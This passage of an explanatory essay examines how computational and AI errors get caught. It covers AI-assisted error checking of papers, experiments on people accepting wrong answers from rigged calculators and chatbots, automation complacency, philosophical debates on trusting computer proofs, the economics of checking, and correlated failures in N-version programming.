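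Such checks need numbers to compare. Neither they nor Lean's kernel can determine whether a researcher chose the right data or drew a sensible conclusion from it, so somebody still has to read the work.

### Using AI to recheck human work

AI has also made it easier to check people's work. A mistake in a 2024 paper about black plastic kitchen utensils drew attention to this possibility. *From e-waste to living space*, by Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, measured flame retardants in household items, some of them apparently made from recycled electronics. It estimated that utensils could expose a person to 34,700 nanograms a day of one of these chemicals, and compared this with a safety limit of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. It gave the limit for a 60-kilogram adult as 42,000 nanograms a day, but the correct figure is 420,000 (60 × 7,000). The estimated exposure was therefore about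 8 percent of the limit rather than 83 percent.

Any reader could have done the multiplication in a few seconds. But the paper passed peer review, and news reports advised people to throw out their spatulas, before Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University, pointed out the error. The journal published a correction that December. The authors said their overall conclusion still stood. That is true of the finding that the chemicals were present, but what made the finding alarming was the comparison with the safety limit, which was off by a factor of ten.

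Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, then gave the paper to OpenAI's o1 model and told it to check the mathematics carefully. The model found the mistake on the first attempt. Volunteers soon set up the Black Spatula Project to use AI to look for errors in other published papers. Mollick's test was encouraging but proved little, because he already knew that the paper contained an error, and the test didn't show whether the model would also report errors in correct papers.

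False alarms matter because serious errors are fairly rare. Suppose that 20 papers in 1,000 contain a serious miscalculation, and that an AI checker catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980. Someone then has to review 67 flagged papers, of which 49, or nearly three-quarters, are sound.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search AI research papers for errors in formulas, calculations, tables and figures. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, so about one in six was a false alarm. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. These counts don't measure how many errors the model missed, and a journal that relied on the model might wrongly treat an unflagged paper as checked.

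It helps if a person can confirm an error that an AI reports without trusting the AI. In *Formalizing CPython* (2026), Andrews and Zhang describe having Claude Opus 5.5 copy parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. They tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, and Claude then tried to prove that the copy behaved properly. By November 2026, the work had covered 16 percent of CPython and produced 418 bug reports. Most were small, but about 55 described ways ordinary Python code could crash CPython or corrupt its memory. A developer who doubts such a report can run the code and see what happens. A second AI agent reviewed each function before it counted as finished, although two agents may well miss the same errors.

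Mathematicians can have their own papers checked in a similar way. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using AI to turn research papers into formal proofs and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. Until recently, this took specialist skill and so much time that few people attempted it. Authors are also well placed to judge whether the Lean statement matches what they meant in the paper.

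## Experiments on whether people notice wrong answers from machines

Joe Schwarcz found the mistake in the black-plastic paper with one multiplication, but its reviewers had read the same figures without noticing it. One case is not enough to measure how often people miss a wrong number, so researchers have given people calculators and chatbots deliberately set up to return wrong answers.

### The lying calculator

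In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) told 240 students in Louisiana that they were helping to test a tutoring program. The students worked through six arithmetic problems with an optional on-screen calculator. For half of them, the calculator added 15 percent to the third and fifth answers and rounded to a whole number. It gave 1,994 − 1,942 as 60 instead of 52, and 6,766 ÷ 12 as 648 instead of 563.83.

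The researchers counted students as suspicious if they typed the calculation in again, or if they saw the wrong answer but entered the right one. Of the 94 students who used the faulty calculator for the subtraction, 20 did one or the other, as did 8 of the 109 who used it for the division. When the program asked for comments at the end, only 4 of the 120 students who had been given wrong answers said they doubted the calculator.

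Typing the problem in again did not help, because the calculator made the same error every time. These counts may understate how many students had doubts, since some may have done nothing about them. They also leave out students who did the sum in their heads.

The researchers wondered whether a 15 percent error was too subtle. They tried larger errors in small pilot studies, and only adding 120 percent to the correct answer made much difference. In a second study, with 120 students in Texas, 1994 − 1942 therefore came out as 114 instead of 52. Half the students saw the problem as bare numbers, while the others had to work out how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. Two new problems had answers that broke basic rules of arithmetic: −9 × −7 came out negative, and 0.5 × 0.9 came out as 3.45.

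A third study repeated the second with 122 students and a small incentive. Twelve of the top-scoring 15 percent would each win a $5 gift card.

| Students who showed suspicion | Study 1 (15% added) | Study 2 (120% added) | Study 3 (120% added, with prizes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
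| −9 × −7 | not asked | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | not asked | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| Reported doubts at the end | 4 of 120 (3%) | 47 of 120 (39%) | 54 of 122 (44%) |

(For the first two problems in Study 3, the article prints 52.21 and 38.30 percent, which do not match its own counts.)

In all three studies, students who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to become suspicious, although they used the calculator as often as the others. Concrete wording made no detectable difference in the first study but a large one in the other two. The larger error seems to have helped mainly when the problem was about a person. For a grandmother's age, 114 is not believable in the way that 60 is, but few students became suspicious when 114 was given as the difference between two numbers without context.

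The prizes did not significantly increase suspicion. Students in the third study scored higher on the numeracy test than those in the first two, which the researchers took as a sign that the prizes had made them try harder. This is weak evidence because the third study tested different students, and many of those in the first two attended another university.

These experiments do not show that calculators destroyed a habit of checking. LaCour and colleagues note that nobody can now test this in a controlled experiment, because nearly everyone uses calculators. They cite research going back to 1982 that found students almost never estimated an answer before working it out.

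### Following a faulty chatbot

A chatbot, unlike a calculator, can give reasons for a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond to such answers in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Each person solved seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

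Most participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. It included a short explanation with each answer.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

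Having the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half its answers were wrong. Their average confidence rating was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it. Chatbot users who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Some press reports say that people accepted 73 percent of the faulty answers, and others say 80 percent. Both figures come from the paper. People accepted 79.8 percent in the first experiment and 73.2 percent across all three experiments, which included groups that had a time limit or earned money for correct answers. In the combined results, people overruled the chatbot and got the puzzle right 19.7 percent of the time, and overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1 percent of the time.

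Both figures cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, they consulted it on 52.8 percent of the puzzles it would get wrong, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42 percent of those puzzles. Some would have made the same mistake anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people are tempted to give, so the 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. For the same reason, a person's agreement with the chatbot was poor evidence that either was right.

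Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer instead of working one out. However, the experiments recorded people's answers, and someone who thought hard but was persuaded by a bad explanation would give the same answer.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Their accuracy fell from 52 to 39 percent when the chatbot was available, and from 47 to 33 percent when it was not. They followed its faulty answers about as often as people with unlimited time did (72 and 75 percent). But in the combined analysis, people with a time limit were much less likely to overrule a faulty answer and find the right one.

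In the third experiment, some people were offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after every puzzle whether they were right. They overruled 42 percent of the faulty answers, compared with 20 percent in the group without payment or feedback. Their accuracy on the puzzles the chatbot got wrong rose from 31 to 46 percent, still well below the 64 percent they achieved on a puzzle without the chatbot.

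Nobody received the money without the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. This matters because the feedback showed participants that the chatbot was unreliable. The air-pollution researchers who used S-Plus also had good reason to want correct results, but they got no such feedback.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. The five experiments, with 3,132 people, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*. People could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose the questions because their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

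In the first four experiments, people in the AI groups could ask for the AI's answer, and in the fifth it appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer did not affect their pay.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
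|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| Second | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led them to miss some questions they would otherwise have gotten right, as well as to answer some they would have left blank. Only the third experiment measured confidence. In the unpaid groups, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. In the paid groups, it averaged 38 without AI and 74 with it.

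Payment made people ask for advice less often and, when AI was available, answer more accurately. It had little effect on how often they declined to answer, even though guessing was expensive. In the fourth experiment, the paid group with AI got 16 percent of questions right and 76 percent wrong, for a loss of 6 cents per question. The paid group without AI lost about half a cent per question.

The participants did not know that the AI's answers were nearly always wrong, so relying on it could have been sensible delegation, contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues argue. Asking a chatbot about film trivia was reasonable, because several leading models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Someone who has just received a plausible answer also has less reason to say "I don't know". The participants' high confidence is harder to justify, because most of them had no evidence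 for the answer beyond the AI's response.

The researchers did not record whether people looked up the answers. The amounts of money at stake were also small, so the experiments cannot show how carefully people would check an answer when a mistake could get them fired or harm a patient.

### When the machine has been right before

The calculator was wrong on two of its first six problems, Shaw and Nave's chatbot on about half, and the film AI on nearly all. Real software is usually far more reliable, and reliability can make people less watchful, which researchers call automation complacency. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and traces the concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the person becomes its supervisor but gets less practice at the skills needed to step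 in when it fails. Later studies found that people monitor reliable machines less closely.

For the same paper, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Such a clear case of someone giving up a habit of checking is rare in the history of computing errors. Others said they had never intended to check work that didn't matter much.

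*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a reliable assistant starts making mistakes. The researchers asked 917 people questions about online videos. Some had an AI assistant that answered helpfully for two rounds of three questions each, then gave plausible wrong answers in the third. Everyone could check the answers, because the videos were always available and lasted at most five minutes.

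In the third round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video got about 20 percent of the answers right. Participants gave 45 percent of the answers about videos shorter than a minute, and 60 percent of those about longer ones, without watching that part. After only six good answers from the AI, many people did not check the seventh. Those who did watch scored only 5 to 9 points below people who had no AI. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 throughout. People chose whether to watch, so the watchers may have been more careful to begin with.

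Dissanayake and colleagues' main experiment used errors more like the silent ones in real software. They gave 36 programmers six tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. On two of the tasks, the code had a fault that the automatic tests did not catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

The programmers found and corrected the fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39 percent. Beginners did so in 17 percent of their tasks and advanced programmers in 57 percent, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, the programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They usually caught faults that made a test fail.

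The programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so the difference does not measure how much longer they spent looking for the fault. After the first three tasks they saw how their code had performed, and their success rate then rose from 28 to 51 percent.

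A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Programmers corrected a silent fault 12 times out of 24 when it came immediately after a task with a failed test, but only once in 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

### When errors are rare

People searching images for targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in X-rays, miss a larger share of them when the targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

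In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people remained about as good at telling targets from harmless objects, but needed more evidence before reporting a target. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from beginners. The effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results.

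Having more people check the same item does not necessarily reduce misses. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1 percent of those images on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If three people each independently have a 49 percent chance of spotting a target, the chance that at least two of them spot it is only 48.5 percent.

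Other evidence suggests that some misses occur because people who seldom see a target get used to answering "no" too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* reported that participants missed few targets when they could correct their answers. This experiment is more relevant to computing than one in which the first answer is final, because a researcher reading a table of results can usually go back and look again.

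Most experiments on rare targets included a target in 2 to 5 percent of trials, and few went below 1 percent. The main exception, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013), used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, puts the data at about 200 million trials. Players were very bad at detecting the rarest items, and the researchers have since repeated the result with more data. But players of a phone game have less reason to be careful than airport staff do.

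Computing errors can be even rarer. Intel estimated that the Pentium got one in 9 billion random divisions wrong. Someone who checked one division every second, day and night, would find an error about once in 285 years. No experiment on human attention comes close to that rate, so the size of the effect for errors this rare is unknown.

The comparison also fails because a gun in an X-ray is visible to anyone who looks in the right place, but a wrong quotient looks like any other number. To recognise the error, a person has to recompute the quotient or already know roughly what it should be. The lying-calculator studies, in which students noticed an absurd age much more often than a wrong quotient, are a better guide.

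Some software errors distort the result every time the program runs, as the S-Plus default and Reinhart and Rogoff's formula did. Programs with such errors are rare, and users who have had years of good results from their software have little reason to suspect it.

A group of users can still find an error that most of its members miss, because one person who notices it can demonstrate it to the rest. In the first calculator study, 4 students in 120 reported doubts. If each of 100 people independently had that chance of reporting an error, the chance of at least one report would be about 97 percent. But the chances are not independent when everyone lacks the same clue, as the users of S-Plus did.

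One way to keep people alert is to plant errors for them to find. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens of letters for a T that was present only 10 percent of the time. When the researchers scattered 50 extra screens containing a T among 250 ordinary ones, and pointed it out after each answer, the students found more of the real targets. Airport scanners already use a similar system, which adds images of weapons to the scans of passengers' bags.

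When the students looked for both T and O, they mainly got better at finding whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Planted mistakes in a spreadsheet might likewise train people to find misplaced decimal points without helping them notice a formula that stops five rows too soon.

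## When it is reasonable to trust a result nobody has recomputed

Nobody can recheck every number they use. The students who believed a rigged calculator had good reason to trust it, because calculators are almost always right. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what kind of reason this is. Some think people need evidence that a computer works before they believe its results, while others think people may believe the results until they find evidence that the computer doesn't work. Someone deciding whether to spend an afternoon checking a result also has to consider how much harm an error could do.

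### Computer proofs as experiments

The argument began with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that reduced the problem to 1,834 cases. A computer took more than a month to check them, and no person could have read through all the computer's steps.

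Two years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians knew the theorem only by experiment, as in science. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) reconstructs the reasoning. The computer reported that every case passed, and carefully written programs reliably give correct results, so every case passes. But reasoning alone cannot establish that such programs are reliable, any more than it can establish that a thermometer is accurate. Tymoczko concluded that knowledge of the theorem "must be qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments" (quoted in the lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*).

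Swart (1980) replied that mathematical truths do not depend on experience, however people discover them. He also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem, which suggests he thought some results were less secure than ordinary theorems. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected that mathematics had always been partly empirical, so the computer had changed nothing fundamental. William Shanks's calculation of π supports their view, because anyone who accepted his 707 decimals was trusting one man to have calculated carefully. But Tymoczko was right that a computer's reliability is an empirical question. Thomas Nicely could not have found his Pentium's division error just by reasoning about arithmetic.

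### Relying on other people

Long before computers, people trusted results they had not checked. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that he can rationally believe, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself, if he has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. These reasons concern the expert's competence, so they add nothing to the evidence about smoking. Someone who insisted on checking everything would hold cruder and less well-tested beliefs, so Hardwig concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational.

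Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team examined more than two million photographs to find 47 of the events it wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Nobody could have repeated the work alone, and anyone who tried would have finished long after better techniques had made the result obsolete.

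Hardwig admits that experts disagree and that a careful person can still end up trusting someone who has no good reasons for a claim. He also says that a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. The chain behind the air-pollution studies lacked such a person, because everyone who used S-Plus could assume that somebody else had checked that the default tolerance was suitable, and apparently nobody had.

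Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, disputes the common view that successful research requires trust. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, points out that scientists question one another closely at conferences and devote much of a paper to justifying their methods. They do, but this scrutiny usually stops at the description of a method. A methods section in 2001 could have named the S-Plus function accurately without giving readers a reason to ask about its tolerance.

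### A right to believe the printout

Tyler Burge, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, rejected Tymoczko's conclusion in 1998 by comparing computers with memory. Suppose a mathematician halfway through a proof remembers proving a minor result that morning. She doesn't test her memory before continuing, and she doesn't include "my memory is reliable" as a step in the proof. Burge holds that she is entitled to rely on what she remembers unless she has reason to doubt it.

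Burge thought Appel and Haken could rely on their computer because it did what they would have done themselves, only faster, and they understood the procedure well enough to say what it was doing at any point. They could therefore believe the printout without evidence that the computer was working, as long as they had no evidence that it wasn't. Engineers still have to test a computer to establish that it can do the reasoning, but in his view those tests are not part of the argument for the four-color theorem.

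Courts have used a similar default. According to *Computer evidence*, a guide from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, a court will presume that a computer was working properly unless some evidence raises doubt. The presumption saves time when nobody disputes the record, but it disadvantages a person who does dispute it and has no access to the program.

Burge's comparison works only if the computer, like memory, passes on a piece of reasoning without changing it. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* quotes Burge's requirement that such a process add "no force to a justification". Alvarado objects that simulations fail this test because programmers have to alter the original equations considerably before a computer can run them. S-Plus similarly replaced the solution of a statistical model with an approximation, and it stopped approximating too early.

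Alvarado also thinks the default is too generous for science. A driver may assume that other cars will stop at a red light, but astronomers did not accept Galileo's telescope until it had passed many sceptical tests. Without such tests, he argues, scientists would defend their computers much as worshippers defend an oracle. Symons and Alvarado (2019) argue in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* that trust in simulations should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory.

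Burge later gave up his claim that people could learn some things from others without their justification depending on experience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he came to see this as a large mistake, because a person must first see or hear the words. The same presumably applies to reading a printout. He kept the view that people may by default believe what others tell them.

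The default of trusting a result unless there is reason to doubt it explains why the air-pollution researchers were not foolish to believe the 0.41 percent figure. But it does not protect against silent errors, which give no reason for doubt.

### Steps that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know every step that affects whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if human limits make it impossible for them to know every such step.

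Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two reasons a person may be unable to check a computation. The steps may be inaccessible, perhaps because the computer discards them too quickly, or they may all be available but too numerous to check. Someone who understands a processor's basic circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but not every step of a climate simulation. Even testing every route through a program soon becomes impossible, because a program that makes 300 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2³⁰⁰ possible routes, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

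Julian Newman argues in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* (2015) that opacity results from poor software engineering, not human limits, and that programmers who divide their work into clear, separate modules can find and correct their mistakes. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering creates opacity too, because a well-designed module is meant to hide its inner workings from its users.

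Several of the errors in this history support Newman, at least in part. The chemistry script was short and public, the fault in the debt spreadsheet was in one formula, and any S-Plus user could have changed the tolerance. A person could have understood each step in minutes. But users did not know which step to examine, and finding the right one gets harder as a program grows.

### Trusting a process because it is reliable

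Durán and Formanek accept that people cannot follow most computations, but argue that people can still be justified in believing the results. They adapt a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. One good cup may be luck, but a reliable machine will probably make the next cup good too, whether or not the drinker knows how it works.

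They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Programmers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements.
- Researchers can build different models of the same thing and see which results they share.
- The techniques may have a history of success and failure.
- Experts can judge whether the assumptions and results are reasonable.

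Researchers compared two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing local populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the population model had 5 to 10 percent more people affected, which the researchers attributed to its assumption that people mix evenly. The agreement is a reason to trust the predicted timing, and the difference indicates how much the predicted size depends on that assumption.

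Before 2002, most of this evidence would have supported trusting S-Plus, but verification on data with a known answer would have exposed the fault. Durán and Formanek consider verification stronger evidence than expert opinion, though they say they cannot measure how much reliability each source provides.

A simulation that uses random numbers is reliable only if the program generating them is reliable. Somebody has to establish that by another reliable method, which then needs checking too. Goldman's theory avoids this regress by requiring only that a process be reliable, not that anyone can show it is. Durán and Formanek think scientists should be able to give reasons for trusting their checks, but acknowledge that their own account doesn't establish where the chain of reasons ends. In practice, people stop when they decide that another check isn't worth the trouble.

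### Answers from opaque AI models

Duede and Davey agree with Burge about the four-colour theorem but do not extend his argument to AI models. They imagine a neural network trained on examples to classify map-colouring cases as passing or failing. It has made no mistakes in testing, and it now classifies all 1,834 cases as passing. Mathematicians would have good grounds for believing this result, but only the kind they have for expecting a coin that has always landed heads to land heads again. Nobody knows what procedure the network follows, so nobody can say that it has done the mathematicians' reasoning for them. Burge took the same view of a mathematical genius whose explanations no one else could follow.

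When people can't follow how a model works, they can check its output instead. In 2023 researchers used a language model to write programs that searched for large "cap sets", collections of points in a special kind of grid with no three in a line. One program found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The model's workings were obscure, but mathematicians could check the 512 points directly.

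When a proof is too long for people to read, Duede and Davey recommend checking it with a program whose own steps people understand. Mathematicians could then know that the theorem was true even if an opaque model had found the proof. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis closely fits this description.

Their argument makes trust a question about the checker rather than the model. They hold that mathematicians may rely on a checker they can understand until they have reason to doubt it. The false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture gave them such a reason, because Lean's official kernel accepted it even though people could read the kernel's code and understood its method. The developers fixed the bug and users ran more checkers, which is the kind of evidence about equipment that Tymoczko thought computer proofs needed. Burge can reply that doubts about one version of a program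 do not make all computer proofs experimental. In practice, the two views lead people to act in much the same way once a bug has been found, but only Tymoczko's gives them a reason to look for bugs before then.

### What a check is worth

Hardwig observed that scientists do not repeat an experiment unless it is important and "something seems fishy about it". Put in terms of money, a check is worth making when

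error rate × chance that the check catches the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $20 and catches 90 percent of errors, and that an uncaught error costs $50,000. If the software gets 1 result in 1,000 wrong, a check is worth 0.001 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $45, so a sensible user makes it. If a better version gets only 1 in 10,000 wrong, the check is worth $4.50 and the user drops it. The break-even point is about 1 error in 2,250 results. The table gives the average outcome for every 1,000 results if the user follows the rule:

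| Error rate | Value of one check | Does the user check? | Errors that slip through | Cost of checks | Loss from errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $45.00 | Yes | 0.1 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 1 in 2,500 | $18.00 | No | 0.4 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $4.50 | No | 0.1 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The software in the last row is ten times as reliable as in the first, but just as many errors slip through because the user has stopped checking. This saved the $20,000 that checking would have cost. If the user had kept checking, only 0.01 errors would have slipped through, but the total cost would have been $20,500 instead of $5,000.

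With a smaller improvement, from an error rate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500, the user stops checking and four times as many errors get through, though the total cost still falls. Users may therefore meet more errors after their software improves, even if they were right to stop checking. Experiments suggest that people also trust machines too much, but following the rule has this effect even without that bias.

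Cheaper checks are worth making at lower error rates. If AI or a simple script cut the price of a check from $20 to $2, the check would be worth making even at an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

The rule is only as reliable as the estimates put into it. Intel and IBM gave very different estimates of how often a Pentium user would meet an error. Many losses, such as the harm from a wrong estimate in a public debate, have no obvious price. A check that shares the error's cause may have almost no chance of catching it, and false alarms add to the work of checking. Hardwig's version depends on a result looking suspicious, but silent errors often look normal, so users are likely to underestimate the error rate.

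### A record that only checks can build

Only results that someone has checked can show how often a program makes errors. S-Plus had produced years of pollution estimates by 2002, but the lack of complaints about them was little evidence that they were right.

Showing that errors are rare takes a surprising number of checks. If a program gets 1 result in 10,000 wrong, there is still a 37 percent chance that 10,000 checks in a row will find no errors. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a user needs enough error-free checks, n, to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

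(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 30,000

At $20 each, these 30,000 checks would cost $600,000. If the check misses a tenth of errors, the user needs about 33,300 checks. To justify dropping the check in the example, the user only has to show that the error rate is below 1 in 2,250, but that still takes about 6,700 error-free checks, which cost about $135,000. A user who stops checking sooner is relying on something other than the record, such as the maker's reputation.

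The calculation also depends on future problems resembling the ones already checked. Vaughan Pratt found that the Pentium's error rate varied enormously from one program to another. S-Plus's default settings were adequate for many problems with larger effects. Durán and Formanek warn against assuming that a method that succeeded in one field will be reliable in another. A new version of the software can also make the record out of date, as Anthropic found when it removed a workaround from Claude's code.

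Some faults tend to recur when a program is used on the same kind of problem. The default tolerance tended to inflate the estimate whenever researchers used it on this kind of pollution data, so hundreds of checks on similar data would have revealed little more than the first few. It makes sense to look for such faults by testing the program carefully when first using it on a new kind of problem and again after each change, instead of spending the same amount on checking every result. Suppose there is 1 chance in 1,000 that a program is unsuitable for a planned series of 100 analyses, each of which would lose $50,000 if it were wrong. A single test with a 90 percent chance of exposing the fault is worth $4,500, because it protects all 100 analyses.

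### Who pays for checking a shared tool

The rule also counts only the losses of the person who pays for the check. Suppose 1,000 people use the same program, and a hidden fault in it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing each of them $50,000. Checking is worth $4.50 to each user and costs $20, so nobody does it. Yet if one user checked and told the others, the check would be worth $4,500 to the group. Economists call such a check a public good because everyone can benefit from it, whether or not they helped pay for it.

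Checking separately would cost everyone $20,000 in all, which would be wasteful because the group needs only one good check and a way to publish the result. But each user would prefer somebody else to do the work, and may take the lack of complaints as a sign that somebody has. If they all reason this way, nobody complains because nobody has checked.

A mistake may also harm people who do not use the program. Reinhart and Rogoff risked their reputations when they averaged the growth rates, but the public would have borne any harm from policies that relied on the result. An author who considers only the personal consequences of a mistake will check less than the public would want.

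The people who found the errors often did far more than their share of the work. Nicely spent months tracing a fault that affected nearly every Pentium owner, and Thomas Herndon spent a semester checking other people's averages. Herndon's professors had in effect found a way to get results checked, by making checking part of a student's training.

Organisations that serve many users can share the cost of checking among them, as the Health Effects Institute did for air-pollution research with money from the EPA and industry. Software and chip makers are also well placed to check, because they know their products and can spread the cost over all their customers. But Intel found the Pentium flaw before Nicely reported it and did not tell its customers, so a maker's check may not help existing users unless the maker publishes what it finds.

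## What makes a second check independent

A second check is less likely to catch an error if the cause of the error also affects the check. Suppose two programs each get 1 percent of their results wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that 30 percent of each program's errors have a common cause, such as a wrong formula that both programmers copied from the same textbook. That cause makes both programs wrong in 0.3 percent of cases, or 30 in 10,000. Their other errors coincide in 0.007 × 0.007 of cases, or about 0.5 in 10,000.

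In the example with the common cause, both programs are wrong at the same time about 30 times as often, and they will probably give the same wrong answer. Two programs that go wrong for unrelated reasons usually give different answers, so comparing the answers still reveals a problem, unless the only possible answers are yes and no.

Improving the second program may hardly help. If its author removed 90% of its unrelated errors, the two programs would still both be wrong in about 30 cases in 10,000. A third program that used the same formula would not help either.

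### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program for the same task. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped this would make safety-critical software extremely reliable, but that depended on the versions failing independently. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its flaps.

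In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decided from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

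Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 percent of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the programs treated numbers as equal if they were very close. The cosines of 0.05° and 0.1° are 0.9999996 and 0.9999985, so a program may treat them as equal although one angle is twice the other. Other students forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Shared faults appeared at both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't fully explain them.

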